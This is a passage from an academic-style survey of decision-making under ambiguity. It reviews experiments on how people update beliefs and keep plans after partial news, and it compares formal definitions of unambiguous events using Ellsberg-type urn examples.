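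After the news, the 46 ambiguity-averse people each chose between red and blue twice. Twenty-nine chose red both times, 6 chose blue both times, 6 kept both of their plans and 5 reversed both. If 23 people had deliberately chosen red and the other 23 had guessed, the expected numbers would be similar, at about 29, 6, 6 and 6. The sample is too small to show that this is what happened, but the data give little reason to think that anyone was deliberately sticking to a plan.

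Someone who uses prior-by-prior updating would choose red twice, and someone who uses maximum likelihood updating would choose blue twice. Dominiak therefore concludes that prior-by-prior updating describes ambiguity-averse people better. A 2000 experiment by Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler led to the same conclusion with similar questions, but it didn't pay people for their choices and it assumed consequentialism.

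The way the Mannheim experimenters settled the bets weakens this comparison. At the end of the session, after everyone had chosen, a participant drew a ball for each question. If the ball for one of the last two questions was yellow, the drawing went on until another colour came up. Those two questions were therefore about the first ball that isn't yellow, which every possible urn is certain to produce. Since no urn made the news more likely than any other, a bettor who uses maximum likelihood and understands the procedure has no reason to discard any urns, and should choose red as well. So should someone who doesn't mind ambiguity and gives every urn equal weight. That person was indifferent between red and blue in the first bet, but now has no reason to shift weight towards the urns with more blue balls, and so gives red a probability of about 0.55.

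The redrawing also made the last two questions identical, because a yellow ball could never count and the 4 euros it would have paid in one of them were irrelevant. To keep both plans, a person had to choose red in one question and blue in the other. This may have made consequentialism look more popular than it would be after a real answer about a single draw. Dominiak accepts that the design involves what Didier Dubois and Henri Prade call "focusing" rather than "learning", meaning that the news gives no information about the urn's contents.

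Paying for every bet worked in the opposite direction. Choosing red in one of the last two questions and blue in the other gave total expected winnings of exactly 4 euros, whatever the urn contained. An ambiguity-averse person who considered the two questions together would have liked this hedge, but only 11 of the 46 chose it.

Being neutral in Ellsberg's original bets didn't guarantee that a person would follow Bayes' rule. Eleven of the 32 neutral people later made choices that no single prior explains, unless those people were close to indifferent. People who kept both principles lost less confidence between the first two bets and the last two than everyone else. Dominiak suggests that people feel surer of a choice when they know an argument for it, but the experiment didn't test this.

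### A hedge that the news destroys

For *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested 157 people in Rotterdam in March 2018. On arrival, each person drew a sealed envelope containing the one decision that would count for payment. Participants earned 9.62 euros on average.

In each session, a participant who didn't know how the others' bets worked filled a bag with 200 numbered cards. Sixty-six were red, and the other 134 were blue or yellow in a proportion that this person chose. Half the cards of each colour had odd numbers and half had even. The bettors named a colour for an odd card and a colour for an even one, and won 10 euros if the drawn card was the colour they had named for it.

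Suppose a bettor chooses blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even. If $M$ of the odd cards are blue, $67-M$ of the even cards are yellow, so exactly 67 of the 200 cards win. Choosing red in both cases gives only 66 winning cards. The bettors then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose a colour again. If the card was odd, red won on 33 of the remaining 100 cards and blue on $M$, and $M$ could be almost zero.

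This is the four-colour urn in another form. An odd card has a known probability of one half, so all the updating rules give the same beliefs afterwards. But the plan to bet on blue relied on the even yellow cards to make up for a shortage of odd blue ones, and learning that the card is odd rules those out. An ambiguity-averse bettor who follows consequentialism should therefore switch to red.

Ellsberg's original bets, offered on a separate bag of 100 cards, identified 51 people as ambiguity-averse. Of these, 22 had chosen a hedge with 67 winning cards. After being told part of the answer, 17 of the 22 switched to red and 4 kept their colour. Among the ambiguity-neutral people who had chosen such a hedge, only 10 percent switched to red.

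The totals for all participants look less decisive, with 73 percent keeping consequentialism and 66 percent keeping dynamic consistency. Much of the support for dynamic consistency comes from 43 people who initially chose red for both odd and even cards. They gave up one winning card, worth 5 cents on average, and most of them could then keep both principles by choosing red again. When Bleichrodt and colleagues don't count such choices as evidence for dynamic consistency, its share falls to 39 percent overall and 18 percent among ambiguity-averse people. They note that these figures are close to the published results of the Mannheim experiment, where they also put the share keeping consequentialism at 73 percent.

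The maxmin theory assumes that ambiguity-averse people value hedges, so it matters why so many people passed up the better one. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that 5 cents may not have been worth the effort of working it out, or that people dislike bets that depend on both a colour and a number. Dominiak's thesis gives evidence of a similar dislike, from an experiment run with Wendelin Schnedler. It offered people bets on the colour of a ball from an unknown urn, including one in which a fair coin decided which colour they were betting on. Of 29 ambiguity-averse people who thought the coin fair and liked both colours equally, only 4 preferred the coin bet, 16 were indifferent and 9 preferred to bet on a definite colour. So 25 of the 29 put no extra value on the kind of mixing that makes a blend of bets on blue and yellow worth 33.33 dollars to a maxmin bettor.

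The Rotterdam design also has limitations. Each person heard only one answer, so the experimenters had to assume that person would have chosen similarly after hearing the other. The test of consequentialism compares bets on two bags filled by different people, and a bettor might have had different beliefs about the two. Nobody knew beforehand that they could choose again, so the experiment can't show whether people foresee changing their minds.

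### Do people foresee the change?

*Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020) uses data from 58 people who each answered 60 questions. A transparent machine kept 4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow balls in constant motion, so people could see that every colour was present but couldn't count the balls. For each question, they divided tokens between the three colours, each with its own rate of return. They then learned that the winning ball was not, say, blue. They lost their tokens on blue and could divide the rest again. One question, picked at random, counted for payment.

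A person who dislikes ambiguity can respond in three ways. A resolute person keeps to their first division of the tokens. A naive person plans as if no news were coming, then divides the tokens again when it arrives. A sophisticated person, like the bettor in Siniscalchi's model, works out in advance what they will want to do after each answer and plans around it. Georgalos fitted a model of each type to each person's choices, as well as the standard model, which uses a single prior and Bayes' rule.

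| Type | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Single prior and Bayes' rule | 28 |
| Sophisticated | 18 |
| Naive | 9 |
| Resolute | 3 |

A person counts as one of the other types only if that type fits significantly better than the single prior, at the 1 percent level. Under another common criterion, 18 people have a single prior and 24 are sophisticated, but still only 3 are resolute. Georgalos says that 5 percent of the people without a single prior were dynamically consistent, but that is the resolute people's share of the whole sample. Their share of the 30 people without a single prior is 10 percent. Either way, hardly anyone kept to a plan they would have preferred to change, which agrees with the results from Mannheim and Rotterdam.

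The share of people who were neutral to ambiguity was also fairly close across studies. The single prior fitted 48 percent of people here, while 38 percent of participants in Mannheim and 42 percent in Rotterdam were neutral. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues found about the same share when people divided budgets without any news.

Georgalos advises treating the types as approximations, since nobody literally maximises these formulas. Some of the apparent changes of plan may have nothing to do with ambiguity. When he added a fifth type, a person with a single prior whose attitude to risk changes after the news, it was the best fit for 17 percent of the sample. The announcements were also artificial, because a computer picked a colour with equal chances and then named one of the other two. "Not yellow" therefore came up about a third of the time. If the computer had drawn from the real balls, half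 of which were yellow, that announcement would have come up a quarter of the time. People knew about this procedure, which Georgalos chose so that they wouldn't learn about the machine's contents as they went along.

In a later experiment, *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) also asked people to divide money twice, and paid only one of two groups according to their choices. They sorted people into the same four types and found that a significant proportion weren't dynamically inconsistent. However, they count sophisticated people as consistent, because their plans already allow for what they will do later, whereas Georgalos counts them as violating dynamic consistency. Naive behaviour was slightly more common in the unpaid group, so payment may affect how consistent people look.

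### Signals of unknown strength

In all these experiments, people learn something definite about the ball. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) studies cases where people get a clue without knowing how strong the evidence is. It uses a control group to account for the ordinary mistakes people make with Bayes' rule.

Their experiment took place in Toronto in March 2018, with a 20-dollar prize and a 7-dollar fee for turning up. A box held 10 balls, and it was equally likely to contain 9 red and 1 black or 1 red and 9 black. Each person picked a colour to bet on and said what known chance of winning they would consider as good as that bet. They then said what that chance would become if a ball from another box was red, and if it was black.

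This other box contained the same 10 balls plus an equal number of extra red and black ones. For the control group, there were 5 extra balls of each colour. For the other group there were either none or 45 of each, and nobody told them how likely either was. If $N$ is the number of extra balls of each colour, the probability of red in the original box after a red clue is

$$\frac{9(9+N)+(1+N)}{10(10+2N)}.$$

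For the control group, this is 0.66. For the other group, it is 0.82 if there are no extra balls and 0.532 if there are 45 of each. After a black clue, the figures are 0.34, 0.18 and 0.468, respectively.

Whatever $N$ is, red and black clues are equally likely. If a person has a single prior and applies Bayes' rule, the average of their answers after each clue should therefore equal their original answer. A maxmin bettor on red would treat a red clue as weak, putting the chance of red at 0.532, and a black clue as strong, putting it at 0.18. These average 0.356, well below the original chance of one half.

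Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analysed 129, leaving out those who gave inconsistent answers or treated a favourable clue as worse than an unfavourable one. Their conclusions are similar with everyone included. In the control group, 50 percent of people gave later answers that averaged within 2.5 percentage points of their original answer. Significantly fewer did so in the group with the unclear clue, at 32 percent.

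People departed from Bayes' rule in both directions. The share whose average fell, as a maxmin bettor's would, grew from 20 percent (12 of 60 people) to 32 percent (22 of 69), and the share whose average rose grew from 30 to 36 percent. So an unclear clue makes people depart from Bayes' rule more often, with most of the increase in the direction that aversion predicts, but the maxmin description still fits less than a third of them. The increase in the share whose average fell is not, by itself, significant at the usual 5 percent level.

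People also tended to react too little to the unclear clue. If both versions of the box are equally likely, the answer after an unfavourable clue is 0.324. Only 3 of the 69 people were close to this, and nearly all the others gave a higher figure. Believing that the box probably had 90 extra balls would explain this without any dislike of ambiguity. Epstein and Halevy therefore judge people by the average of their answers, which has to match the original answer whatever they believe about the extra balls.

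Yucheng Liang found that people underreact to information of uncertain accuracy, and more so when the news is good, according to Epstein and Halevy and to Shishkin and Ortoleva's *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019). In an experiment by Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), the rule for sending messages depended on draws from urns with unknown contents. People's reactions were related to their attitude to ambiguity, but they reacted similarly when the odds governing the rule were known.

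### The missing dilation

Shishkin and Ortoleva tested dilation directly, with a design much like the coin and the 50-ball urn. An urn held 50 balls of each of two colours, and people could win 20 dollars by betting on a colour of their choice. The computer drew a ball and told them its colour, but whether the message was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips, in two colours and unknown proportions. Participants got 25 dollars for completing the session, plus whatever one randomly chosen question earned them.

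Suppose a bettor thinks the chance that the message is true is between 0.2 and 0.8. After either message, the probability of each colour could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A risk-neutral maxmin bettor would value the bet at 10 dollars before the message and 4 dollars after it, whichever colour they back. They should also be willing to pay not to receive the message. Maximum likelihood updating and the ratio rule make the same prediction as prior-by-prior updating, because each message has probability one half under every prior.

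Most ambiguity-averse participants gave the bet exactly the same value before and after the message, and they typically valued the message itself at zero. People who disliked ambiguity strongly were no more likely to lower their valuation than people who disliked it a little. People who liked ambiguity raised their valuations substantially, and the more they liked it, the more they raised them.

That difference between the two groups may come partly from how the experiment measured them. Shishkin and Ortoleva classify people by comparing the values they gave to bets on the known urn and on an unknown one. They then measure the effect of the message by comparing a person's later value with the same earlier value for the known urn. Someone who set that earlier value too low would appear both to like ambiguity and to be encouraged by the message. Someone who set it too high would appear ambiguity-averse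 and discouraged. Such errors could therefore produce some of the rise among people who like ambiguity, but they would also make valuations fall among those who dislike it. Valuations in that second group didn't fall, so the result for ambiguity-averse people is more secure.

If people had applied either of the two main rules and then chosen by the worst case, their valuations would have fallen, so most of them must not have done both. Shishkin and Ortoleva see several possible explanations. People may follow something like the proxy rule, although its exact formula doesn't apply here, just as it didn't apply to the coin and the urn. They may be keeping to a plan they made before the message, as Hanany and Klibanoff recommend. Or they may use one of the standard rules but ignore messages that would only make them worse off. Tang's rule, which also prevents dilation, fits the result too.

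The planning experiments count against one of these explanations, because very few people in Mannheim, Rotterdam or Georgalos's study seemed to keep to plans that consequentialism would have them drop. It would be surprising if most people were doing so here. Ignoring a message because it may be a lie takes much less effort than keeping to such a plan. It would also explain why people in Rotterdam paid attention to "odd" or "even", which was certainly true and changed which cards could win.

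The finding is a problem for applications that rely on dilation, such as the persuasion scheme with two random devices. The pattern in Shishkin and Ortoleva's data reversed when the payoff urn was itself ambiguous. People who disliked ambiguity slightly raised their valuations after the message, and people who liked it lowered them. The theory makes no general prediction in that case.

### Rule, attitude or mistake

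None of these experiments cleanly compares prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating. In the Rotterdam cards, Epstein and Halevy's boxes, and Shishkin and Ortoleva's messages, the news had the same probability under every prior, so the two rules agree. They also agree in Georgalos's model, because the prior in his set that is worst for red gives all the spare probability to blue, which also makes "not yellow" as likely as it can be. Only the Mannheim questions could have separated the rules, but the redrawing removed the evidence that maximum likelihood depends on.

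A better test would use a single real draw and a truthful answer to "Is it yellow?". It would also need to measure what people would pay for the bet, because prior-by-prior updating and the ratio rule both favour red but value the bet very differently. Some people may also choose red without updating at all, because it is the only colour whose number they know.

People's attitudes to ambiguity can also make it hard to tell how they update. Someone in Epstein and Halevy's experiment might keep the whole range of probabilities after each clue but value a bet halfway between its best and worst cases. This person would put the probability of red at 0.676 after a red clue, the midpoint of 0.532 and 0.82, and at 0.324 after a black clue. These average one half, so the person would look like a Bayesian. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, the same person would leave their valuation unchanged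 even though their range of probabilities had widened. They would also seem ambiguity-neutral in Ellsberg's two-urn bets, so this way of valuing bets might explain some of the ambiguity-neutral people whose valuations didn't move, but not the ambiguity-averse ones.

Ordinary mistakes are the hardest explanation to rule out. Half of Epstein and Halevy's control group departed from Bayes' rule even though they knew every probability. The original bet had a known one-half chance of winning, but 45 percent of people valued it at less than 0.475. In the control group, 21 of the 30 people who got that chance about right also followed Bayes' rule, compared with 9 of the 30 who didn't. With the unclear clue, the figures were 16 of 32 and 6 of 37. So some of what looks like an attitude to unclear information may be trouble with combining probabilities in stages. Epstein and Halevy argue that random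 errors would make the difference between their groups smaller, because an unclear clue gives people two calculations to average. That is a fair answer about random errors, but it doesn't cover people who find the harder problem too much and fall back on a rule of thumb.

The planning experiments by Dominiak and colleagues and by Bleichrodt and colleagues had no comparable control group, in which people knew exactly how many balls or cards of each colour there were. So we can't tell how many of the people who dropped their plans would have done the same with an unambiguous urn.

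## Which events should be called unambiguous

An experimenter adding that control group would have to decide what makes news unambiguous, which theorists disagree about. Some judge this by the event's probability and others by how the bettor chooses. The two approaches sometimes give different answers in the urns covered so far.

### Four tests

By the simplest test, an event is unambiguous if every prior gives it the same probability. Amarante and Filiz (2004), in *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility*, describe a way to check this from a bettor's choices, which they credit to Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci. If the event is unambiguous, any two bets that the bettor finds equally good remain equally good after each is blended with the same bet on whether the event occurs.

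The blue-or-green urn holds 30 blue or green balls, 30 red or yellow balls and 30 balls of any colour. A 100-dollar bet on "blue or green" is worth 33.33 dollars in cash. Mixing that bet half and half with a 100-dollar bet on "red or yellow" pays 50 dollars whatever happens. Mixing the 33.33 dollars in cash with the same bet pays 16.67 dollars on blue or green and 66.67 on red or yellow, and is still worth only 33.33 dollars. "Blue or green" is therefore ambiguous, because the bet and the cash are worth the same alone but not when mixed with the bet on "red or yellow".

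Epstein and Zhang start from Ellsberg's bets, where changing the payoff on yellow changes whether people prefer to bet on red or blue. To test an event $E$, they take two sets of cases outside it, $A$ and $B$. One bet pays a larger prize on $A$ and a smaller one on $B$, and the other swaps the two prizes. Both bets pay the same in all other cases, including a fixed amount on $E$, so the choice between them shows which of $A$ and $B$ the bettor considers more likely. $E$ is unambiguous if changing the fixed amount never reverses that choice, whatever $A$ and $B$ are, and if its complement passes the same test.

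The test has to try every possible payoff on the remaining cases, because those payoffs can change the result. Epstein and Zhang suggest an example that fits the three-colour urn with 60 white or black balls added, where the number of white balls always equals the number of blue. If white and black pay nothing, a 100-dollar bet on red is worth 20 dollars and one on blue is worth nothing. If yellow also pays 100 dollars, the bets are worth 20 and 40 dollars, so the preference reverses. But if white pays 100 dollars, red is better whether yellow pays nothing (20 dollars against nothing) or 100 dollars (60 against 40). Someone who tried only those payoffs would miss that yellow is ambiguous.

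Zhang's own test, used earlier on the four-colour urn, also requires a fixed payoff on $E$ but compares any two bets outside it. Nehring's requires $E$ to have the same total weight however the payoffs rank the colours. For a maxmin bettor, using the lower probabilities as the capacity in Nehring's test, the results are:

| Event | All priors agree | Epstein and Zhang | Zhang | Nehring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
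| "Not red", three-colour urn | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Not yellow", three-colour urn | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Black or red", four-colour urn | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Blue or green", blue-or-green urn | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Amarante and Filiz treat Nehring's definition as equivalent to agreement among the priors, which the third row seems to contradict. The two are equivalent when the capacity is convex, because the weights for each ranking then form one of the priors, but the capacity of the four-colour urn isn't convex. If black pays the most, followed by grey, red and white, the weights are 0 for black and red and 1/2 for grey and white. "Black or red" therefore gets no weight, although it has 50 balls in every possible urn. No possible urn matches these weights, since there are always as many white balls as black.

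### Probability, agreement and plans

Whether news is unambiguous usually matters because of what follows from it. A bettor may want to know the probability of the news beforehand, have one answer about what to believe afterwards, or be sure that a plan will still look good once the news arrives.

| News | Known probability | Updating rules agree | Plans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not red" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
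| "Not yellow" | No | No | No |
| "Black or red" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Blue or green" | No | Yes | Yes |

"Black or red" shows that the rules agree when the bettor knows the probability of the news, but that the bettor may still abandon earlier plans. "Blue or green" shows that the rules can agree, and the bettor can keep to those plans, without knowing that probability.

The rules can agree even when the probability of the event is unknown and plans fail. In the example of the coin and the urn of 50 blue or green balls, suppose the coin is biased, with a probability of heads anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. After heads, every rule gives blue a lower probability of 0. If the coin lands tails, the bettor gets 100 dollars for a green ball and nothing for a blue one. If it lands heads, the bettor can choose either 100 dollars on blue, or 100 dollars on green and 1 dollar on blue. Before the toss, planning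 to take the first option is worth 33.33 dollars and planning to take the second is worth 33 cents. After heads, the first option is worth nothing and the second is worth 1 dollar.

### What Zhang's test requires of the priors

Amarante and Filiz work out which sets of priors make an event pass Zhang's test. Their answer applies to bets that pay a fixed amount either on the event or outside it. The bettor must value all such bets as if the set of priors were

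$$\{\gamma P_1+(1-\gamma)P_2:\ \alpha\le\gamma\le\beta,\ P_1\in\Pi_1,\ P_2\in\Pi_2\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability of the event, $\Pi_1$ is a set of distributions inside it and $\Pi_2$ is a set of distributions outside it. The event's probability can vary from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, but it must vary independently of what happens inside and outside. The priors agree on the event exactly when $\alpha=\beta$.

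This is a rectangular set for the question "Did the event occur?", which is also why the rules agree after an event that passes. If the smallest probability of some part of the event, given the event, is $m$, then the lower probability of that part is $\alpha m$, and the ratio rule gives $\alpha m/\alpha=m$. Maximum likelihood updating also gives $m$, because setting $\gamma=\beta$ doesn't affect the distributions inside the event.

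For "black or red", $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1/2, and the condition holds for bets with a fixed payoff on one side. But the actual set of priors links the number of black balls to the number of grey ones, and the value of a bet on "black or grey" depends on that link. Plans remain optimal after updating in general only if the two sides are also independent of each other.

Amarante and Filiz overlook this in another theorem. They claim that when the priors agree on an event, the value of *every* bet is the weighted sum of its worst case inside the event and its worst case outside. In the four-colour urn, the worst case for a bet on "black or grey" is 0 on each side, so the sum is 0. But 50 of the 100 balls are black or grey, so the bet is worth 50 dollars. The theorem assumes that any event can be divided into events as small as one likes, which isn't true of 100 balls. Spinning a wheel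 after each draw would satisfy that assumption without changing any of these values, so the urn with the wheel is a counterexample. The sum is correct for bets with a fixed payoff on one side, and their result about Zhang's test covers only those bets.

One of their examples can be restated as an urn of 24 balls, with either 6 red, 2 blue and 16 yellow or 9 red, 3 blue and 12 yellow. The probability of "red or blue" is 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. But three quarters of the red or blue balls are red in both cases, so after learning "red or blue" the bettor gives red a probability of 3/4 under any updating rule. The bettor also still wants to follow the plans made before learning this. In the blue-or-green urn, this pattern required complete ignorance inside the event, because the bettor also had to fit the Choquet theory. A maxmin bettor needs only independence.

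Researchers disagree about whether "red or blue" should count as unambiguous here. Amarante and Filiz think the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ makes no substantial difference, because someone who knows the two conditional sets and the range for $\gamma$ can reconstruct all the bettor's priors. Nehring calls definitions based on this condition "too weak".

Nehring's objection seems right if "unambiguous" is to keep its connection with Ellsberg. In the blue-or-green urn, bets on "blue or green" and on "red or yellow" are each worth 33.33 dollars, so the bettor would rather bet on a fair coin than on either, which is the usual sign of ambiguity aversion. Zhang's test identifies a useful property, but the property is that the event's probability is independent, not that it is known.

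Amarante and Filiz also ask why an event's complement should have to pass Zhang's test too. In the 24-ball urn, red trivially passes one half of the test, because bets that differ only on red differ in a single payoff. The other half fixes the payoff on red and varies the payoffs on blue and yellow. Suppose one bet pays 200 dollars on blue and 100 on yellow, and another pays 100 on blue and 118 on yellow. If red pays nothing, the bets are worth 75 and 71.50 dollars, but if red pays 100 dollars, they are worth 108.33 and 109. Red fails this half because its payoff changes which bet the bettor prefers.

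A practical reason for requiring the condition to hold for both an event and its complement is that people usually get news as the answer to a question. Someone who asks "Is it red?" may hear "no", and in this urn that answer can lead them to change their plan.

### Small urns and the families of events that pass

Amarante and Filiz prove that the same events pass Epstein and Zhang's test and Zhang's own test for maxmin bettors, as long as any event can be divided into smaller ones. In an ordinary urn, the two tests can disagree. Suppose the urn holds either 20 red, 10 blue and 60 yellow balls or 45 red, 15 blue and 30 yellow. Red outnumbers blue in both cases, so a bettor choosing between red and blue for the larger prize always picks red, whatever yellow pays. Yellow therefore passes Epstein and Zhang's test.

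The event "red or blue" fails Zhang's definition of unambiguous, because the ranking of two bets on it depends on what yellow pays. One bet pays 100 dollars on red, and the other pays 70 dollars on red or blue. If yellow pays nothing, they are worth 22.22 and 23.33 dollars, so the bettor prefers the second. If yellow pays 100 dollars, they are worth 83.33 and 80 dollars, so the bettor prefers the first. The preference changes because red's share of the red and blue balls is 2/3 in one urn and 3/4 in the other.

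Adding a spinner that lands on a marked sector 40 percent of the time lets Epstein and Zhang's test detect the difference. "Red and the marked sector" is less likely than blue in the first urn and more likely in the second. If yellow pays nothing, a bet that pays 100 dollars on "red and the marked sector" is worth 8.89 dollars, and one on blue is worth 11.11. If yellow also pays 100 dollars, the bets are worth 53.33 and 50 dollars. The preference reverses, and yellow now fails both tests.

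The same urn without the spinner also illustrates Kopylov's correction, that the events passing these tests may form only a mosaic and not a $\lambda$-system. Red passes Epstein and Zhang's test because yellow outnumbers blue in both urns. Yellow also passes, but "red or yellow" fails. Suppose one bet pays 400 dollars on red and 300 on yellow, and a second swaps those prizes. If blue pays nothing, the first bet is better, at 288.89 dollars against 283.33. If blue pays 300 dollars, the second is better, at 333.33 against 322.22. The events that pass therefore don't form a $\lambda$-system, though they can still form a mosaic because blue, the remaining colour, also fails.

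Amarante and Filiz show that this can't happen to a maxmin bettor when events are finely divisible. They prove that if an event passes but has no known probability, no smaller event inside it passes. Two such events can therefore be disjoint only if they are complements, and the events of known probability already form a $\lambda$-system.

Their proof also creates a difficulty for Epstein and Zhang, who derive the bettor's probabilities by assuming that unambiguous events can always be divided into small unambiguous ones. For a maxmin bettor, that assumption excludes every event of unknown probability that meets Epstein and Zhang's definition of unambiguous, such as "blue or green".

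Nehring's condition gives a family that is also closed under intersections. Amarante (2003), in *Ambiguity, Measurability and Multiple Priors*, points out that under Carathéodory's standard test in measure theory, a set is measurable if it splits every other set into two parts whose sizes add up to the size of that other set. Applied to upper probabilities, this test is the same as Nehring's condition on lower probabilities, and the sets that pass always form an algebra.

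Amarante's example amounts to an eight-ball version of Zhang's urn. The urn holds either three red, one black, three grey and one white ball, or one red, three black, one grey and three white. "Black or red" and "black or grey" each have a probability of 1/2 in both cases, but only the impossible and certain events pass Carathéodory's test. Amarante therefore calls an event unambiguous when all the priors give it the same probability.

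### When an event and its complement add up to one

Dominiak and Schipper (2019) warn in *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* that when the capacities of an event and its complement add up to 1, the event is guaranteed to be unambiguous only if the capacity is convex or concave. They use Nehring's definition of an unambiguous event to define belief in games, where a player believes an event if it is unambiguous and has a capacity of 1.

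For a convex capacity with $\nu(E)+\nu(E^c)=1$, every prior in the core gives $E$ the same probability, so $\nu(B\cup E)=\nu(E)+\nu(B\cap E^c)$ for any event $B$. Convexity then gives

$$\nu(B)+\nu(E)\le\nu(B\cup E)+\nu(B\cap E)=\nu(E)+\nu(B\cap E^c)+\nu(B\cap E),$$

and cancelling $\nu(E)$ leaves $\nu(B)\le\nu(B\cap E)+\nu(B\cap E^c)$. Convexity also gives the opposite inequality, because the two parts don't overlap, so Nehring's condition holds. The argument fails in the four-colour urn, whose capacity isn't convex.

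The shortcut can fail more badly for a bettor who is partly optimistic. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012), in *When Is Ambiguity Attitude Constant?*, study bettors who combine a best guess with the best and worst possible payoffs. Suppose a bettor on the three-colour urn puts weight 1/4 on the worst payoff, 1/4 on the best and 1/2 on the average payoff when all colours are equally likely. The capacity of each colour is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac5{12}$, and that of each pair is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac7{12}$, so the capacities of every event and its complement add up to 1.

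Yet this bettor's choices depend on the payoff on yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the bettor values a bet paying 100 dollars on red at 41.67 and a bet paying 40 dollars on red or blue at 23.33. If yellow pays 100 dollars in both bets, the values become 58.33 and 65, so the preference reverses. The bettor's optimism about an event offsets pessimism about its complement, so the two capacities add up to 1 even though neither event is unambiguous.

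Eichberger and colleagues also ask when news leaves a bettor's degree of pessimism unchanged. Their bettors value a bet by a weighted average of its worst and best expected payoffs over a set of priors, and the weights express their pessimism. They update the resulting capacity with the closed formula given earlier for prior-by-prior updating. The weights stay the same after $E$ if, whenever $E$ is divided into two parts, adding $E^c$ raises the lower probability of each part by the same amount. If $E$ is "not red", adding red raises the lower probabilities of blue and yellow by 1/3 each, so the condition holds. If $E$ is "not yellow", adding yellow raises the lower probability of red by 0 and that of blue by 2/3, so the condition fails.

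If the bettor starts with equal weights on the worst and best cases, the formula gives red and blue 1/2 each after "not yellow". Red's probability now ranges from 1/3 to 1, so a value of 1/2 requires a weight of 3/4 on the worst case. Blue's ranges from 0 to 2/3, so the same value requires a weight of only 1/4 on the worst case, and no single degree of pessimism fits both colours. Eichberger and colleagues show that one half of Zhang's condition on the capacity is enough to prevent this mismatch.

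### Rankings that all the priors share

For some rankings of bets, it doesn't matter whether the news was ambiguous. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2008), in *Revealed ambiguity and its consequences*, connect a form of dynamic consistency with updating by Bayes' rule. Faro and Lefort (2019) explain in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* that this result concerns only the rankings on which all the priors agree. If these rankings satisfy consequentialism and dynamic consistency, the bettor must update each prior by Bayes' rule.

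The three-colour urn shows the problem with the other rules. Before the news "not yellow", some priors make red more likely than blue and others make blue more likely. Afterwards, maximum likelihood updating ranks blue above red, and the ratio rule ranks red above blue. Both rules produce a unanimous ranking that didn't exist before, whereas prior-by-prior updating neither adds nor removes unanimous rankings.

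Faro and Lefort extend this to the bettor's actual choices, which also have to cover cases where the priors disagree. They impose two conditions. If two bets pay the same outside the event and one is better under every prior, the bettor must favour that one after the news. If a bet pays a fixed amount outside the event, then after the news the bettor must choose that amount for certain over the bet, unless the bet is better under every prior.

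Suppose the sure amount is 30 dollars. A bet that pays 100 dollars on red, nothing on blue and 30 on yellow is worth at least 30 dollars in every urn, so after learning that the ball is not yellow, the bettor must prefer the bet on red to 30 dollars. If the sure amount is 40 dollars, the bet that pays 40 on yellow instead is worth only 33.33 dollars in the urn with 60 blue balls, so the bettor must take the cash. The bettor switches at 33.33 dollars, which is the maxmin value of the bet on red after prior-by-prior updating.

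This consistency holds after all four pieces of news in the table, including "not yellow", so it can't help us decide which of them are unambiguous. Plans fail only where the priors disagree and the bettor has to choose by the worst case. Faro and Lefort argue that such choices need not be dynamically consistent.

### Ambiguous compared with what?

Whether an event is ambiguous also depends on what the bettor already knows. In the three-colour urn, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 before the news "not yellow" and anywhere from 1/3 to 1 after it. The event "not yellow" was ambiguous before the news but now has probability 1 under every prior, so Gul and Pesendorfer treat an observed event as no longer ambiguous.

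An ambiguous event can also become unambiguous. In the 24-ball urn, the probability of red is at first between 1/4 and 3/8, but it is exactly 3/4 once the bettor learns that the ball is red or blue. So a list of unambiguous events applies only to one state of information, and a bettor who expects news needs a separate list for each possible answer.

If ambiguity is defined by choices, which events count as ambiguous also depends on the choices available. If an urn holds only red and blue balls in unknown proportions, both colours pass Epstein and Zhang's test for unambiguous events, because the bettor always prefers a larger prize on one colour, whatever the prize on the other. Epstein and Zhang accept this result because no choice between bets on that urn alone would reveal the ambiguity.

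They then add an urn with known contents. The bettor in their example would rather bet on an event in the known urn than on the matching event in the unknown one, but treats each urn on its own as if its probabilities were known. When all the bets are available, events in the known urn pass the test and those in the unknown urn fail. An observer who saw only the bets on the unknown urn would call every event in it unambiguous.

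Choices can also make known probabilities look unknown. The bettor from the four-colour urn knows it has 25 balls of each colour but squares the probability of getting at least a given amount. "Black or red" then has a capacity of 1/4, and so does its complement. Someone who described these choices with a set of priors would conclude that the bettor thought the probability of "black or red" could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. Under Epstein and Zhang's definition, every event in that urn is unambiguous, since the bettor always considers an event with more balls more likely. They admit they are assuming that such a bettor believes what the experimenter said about the urn.
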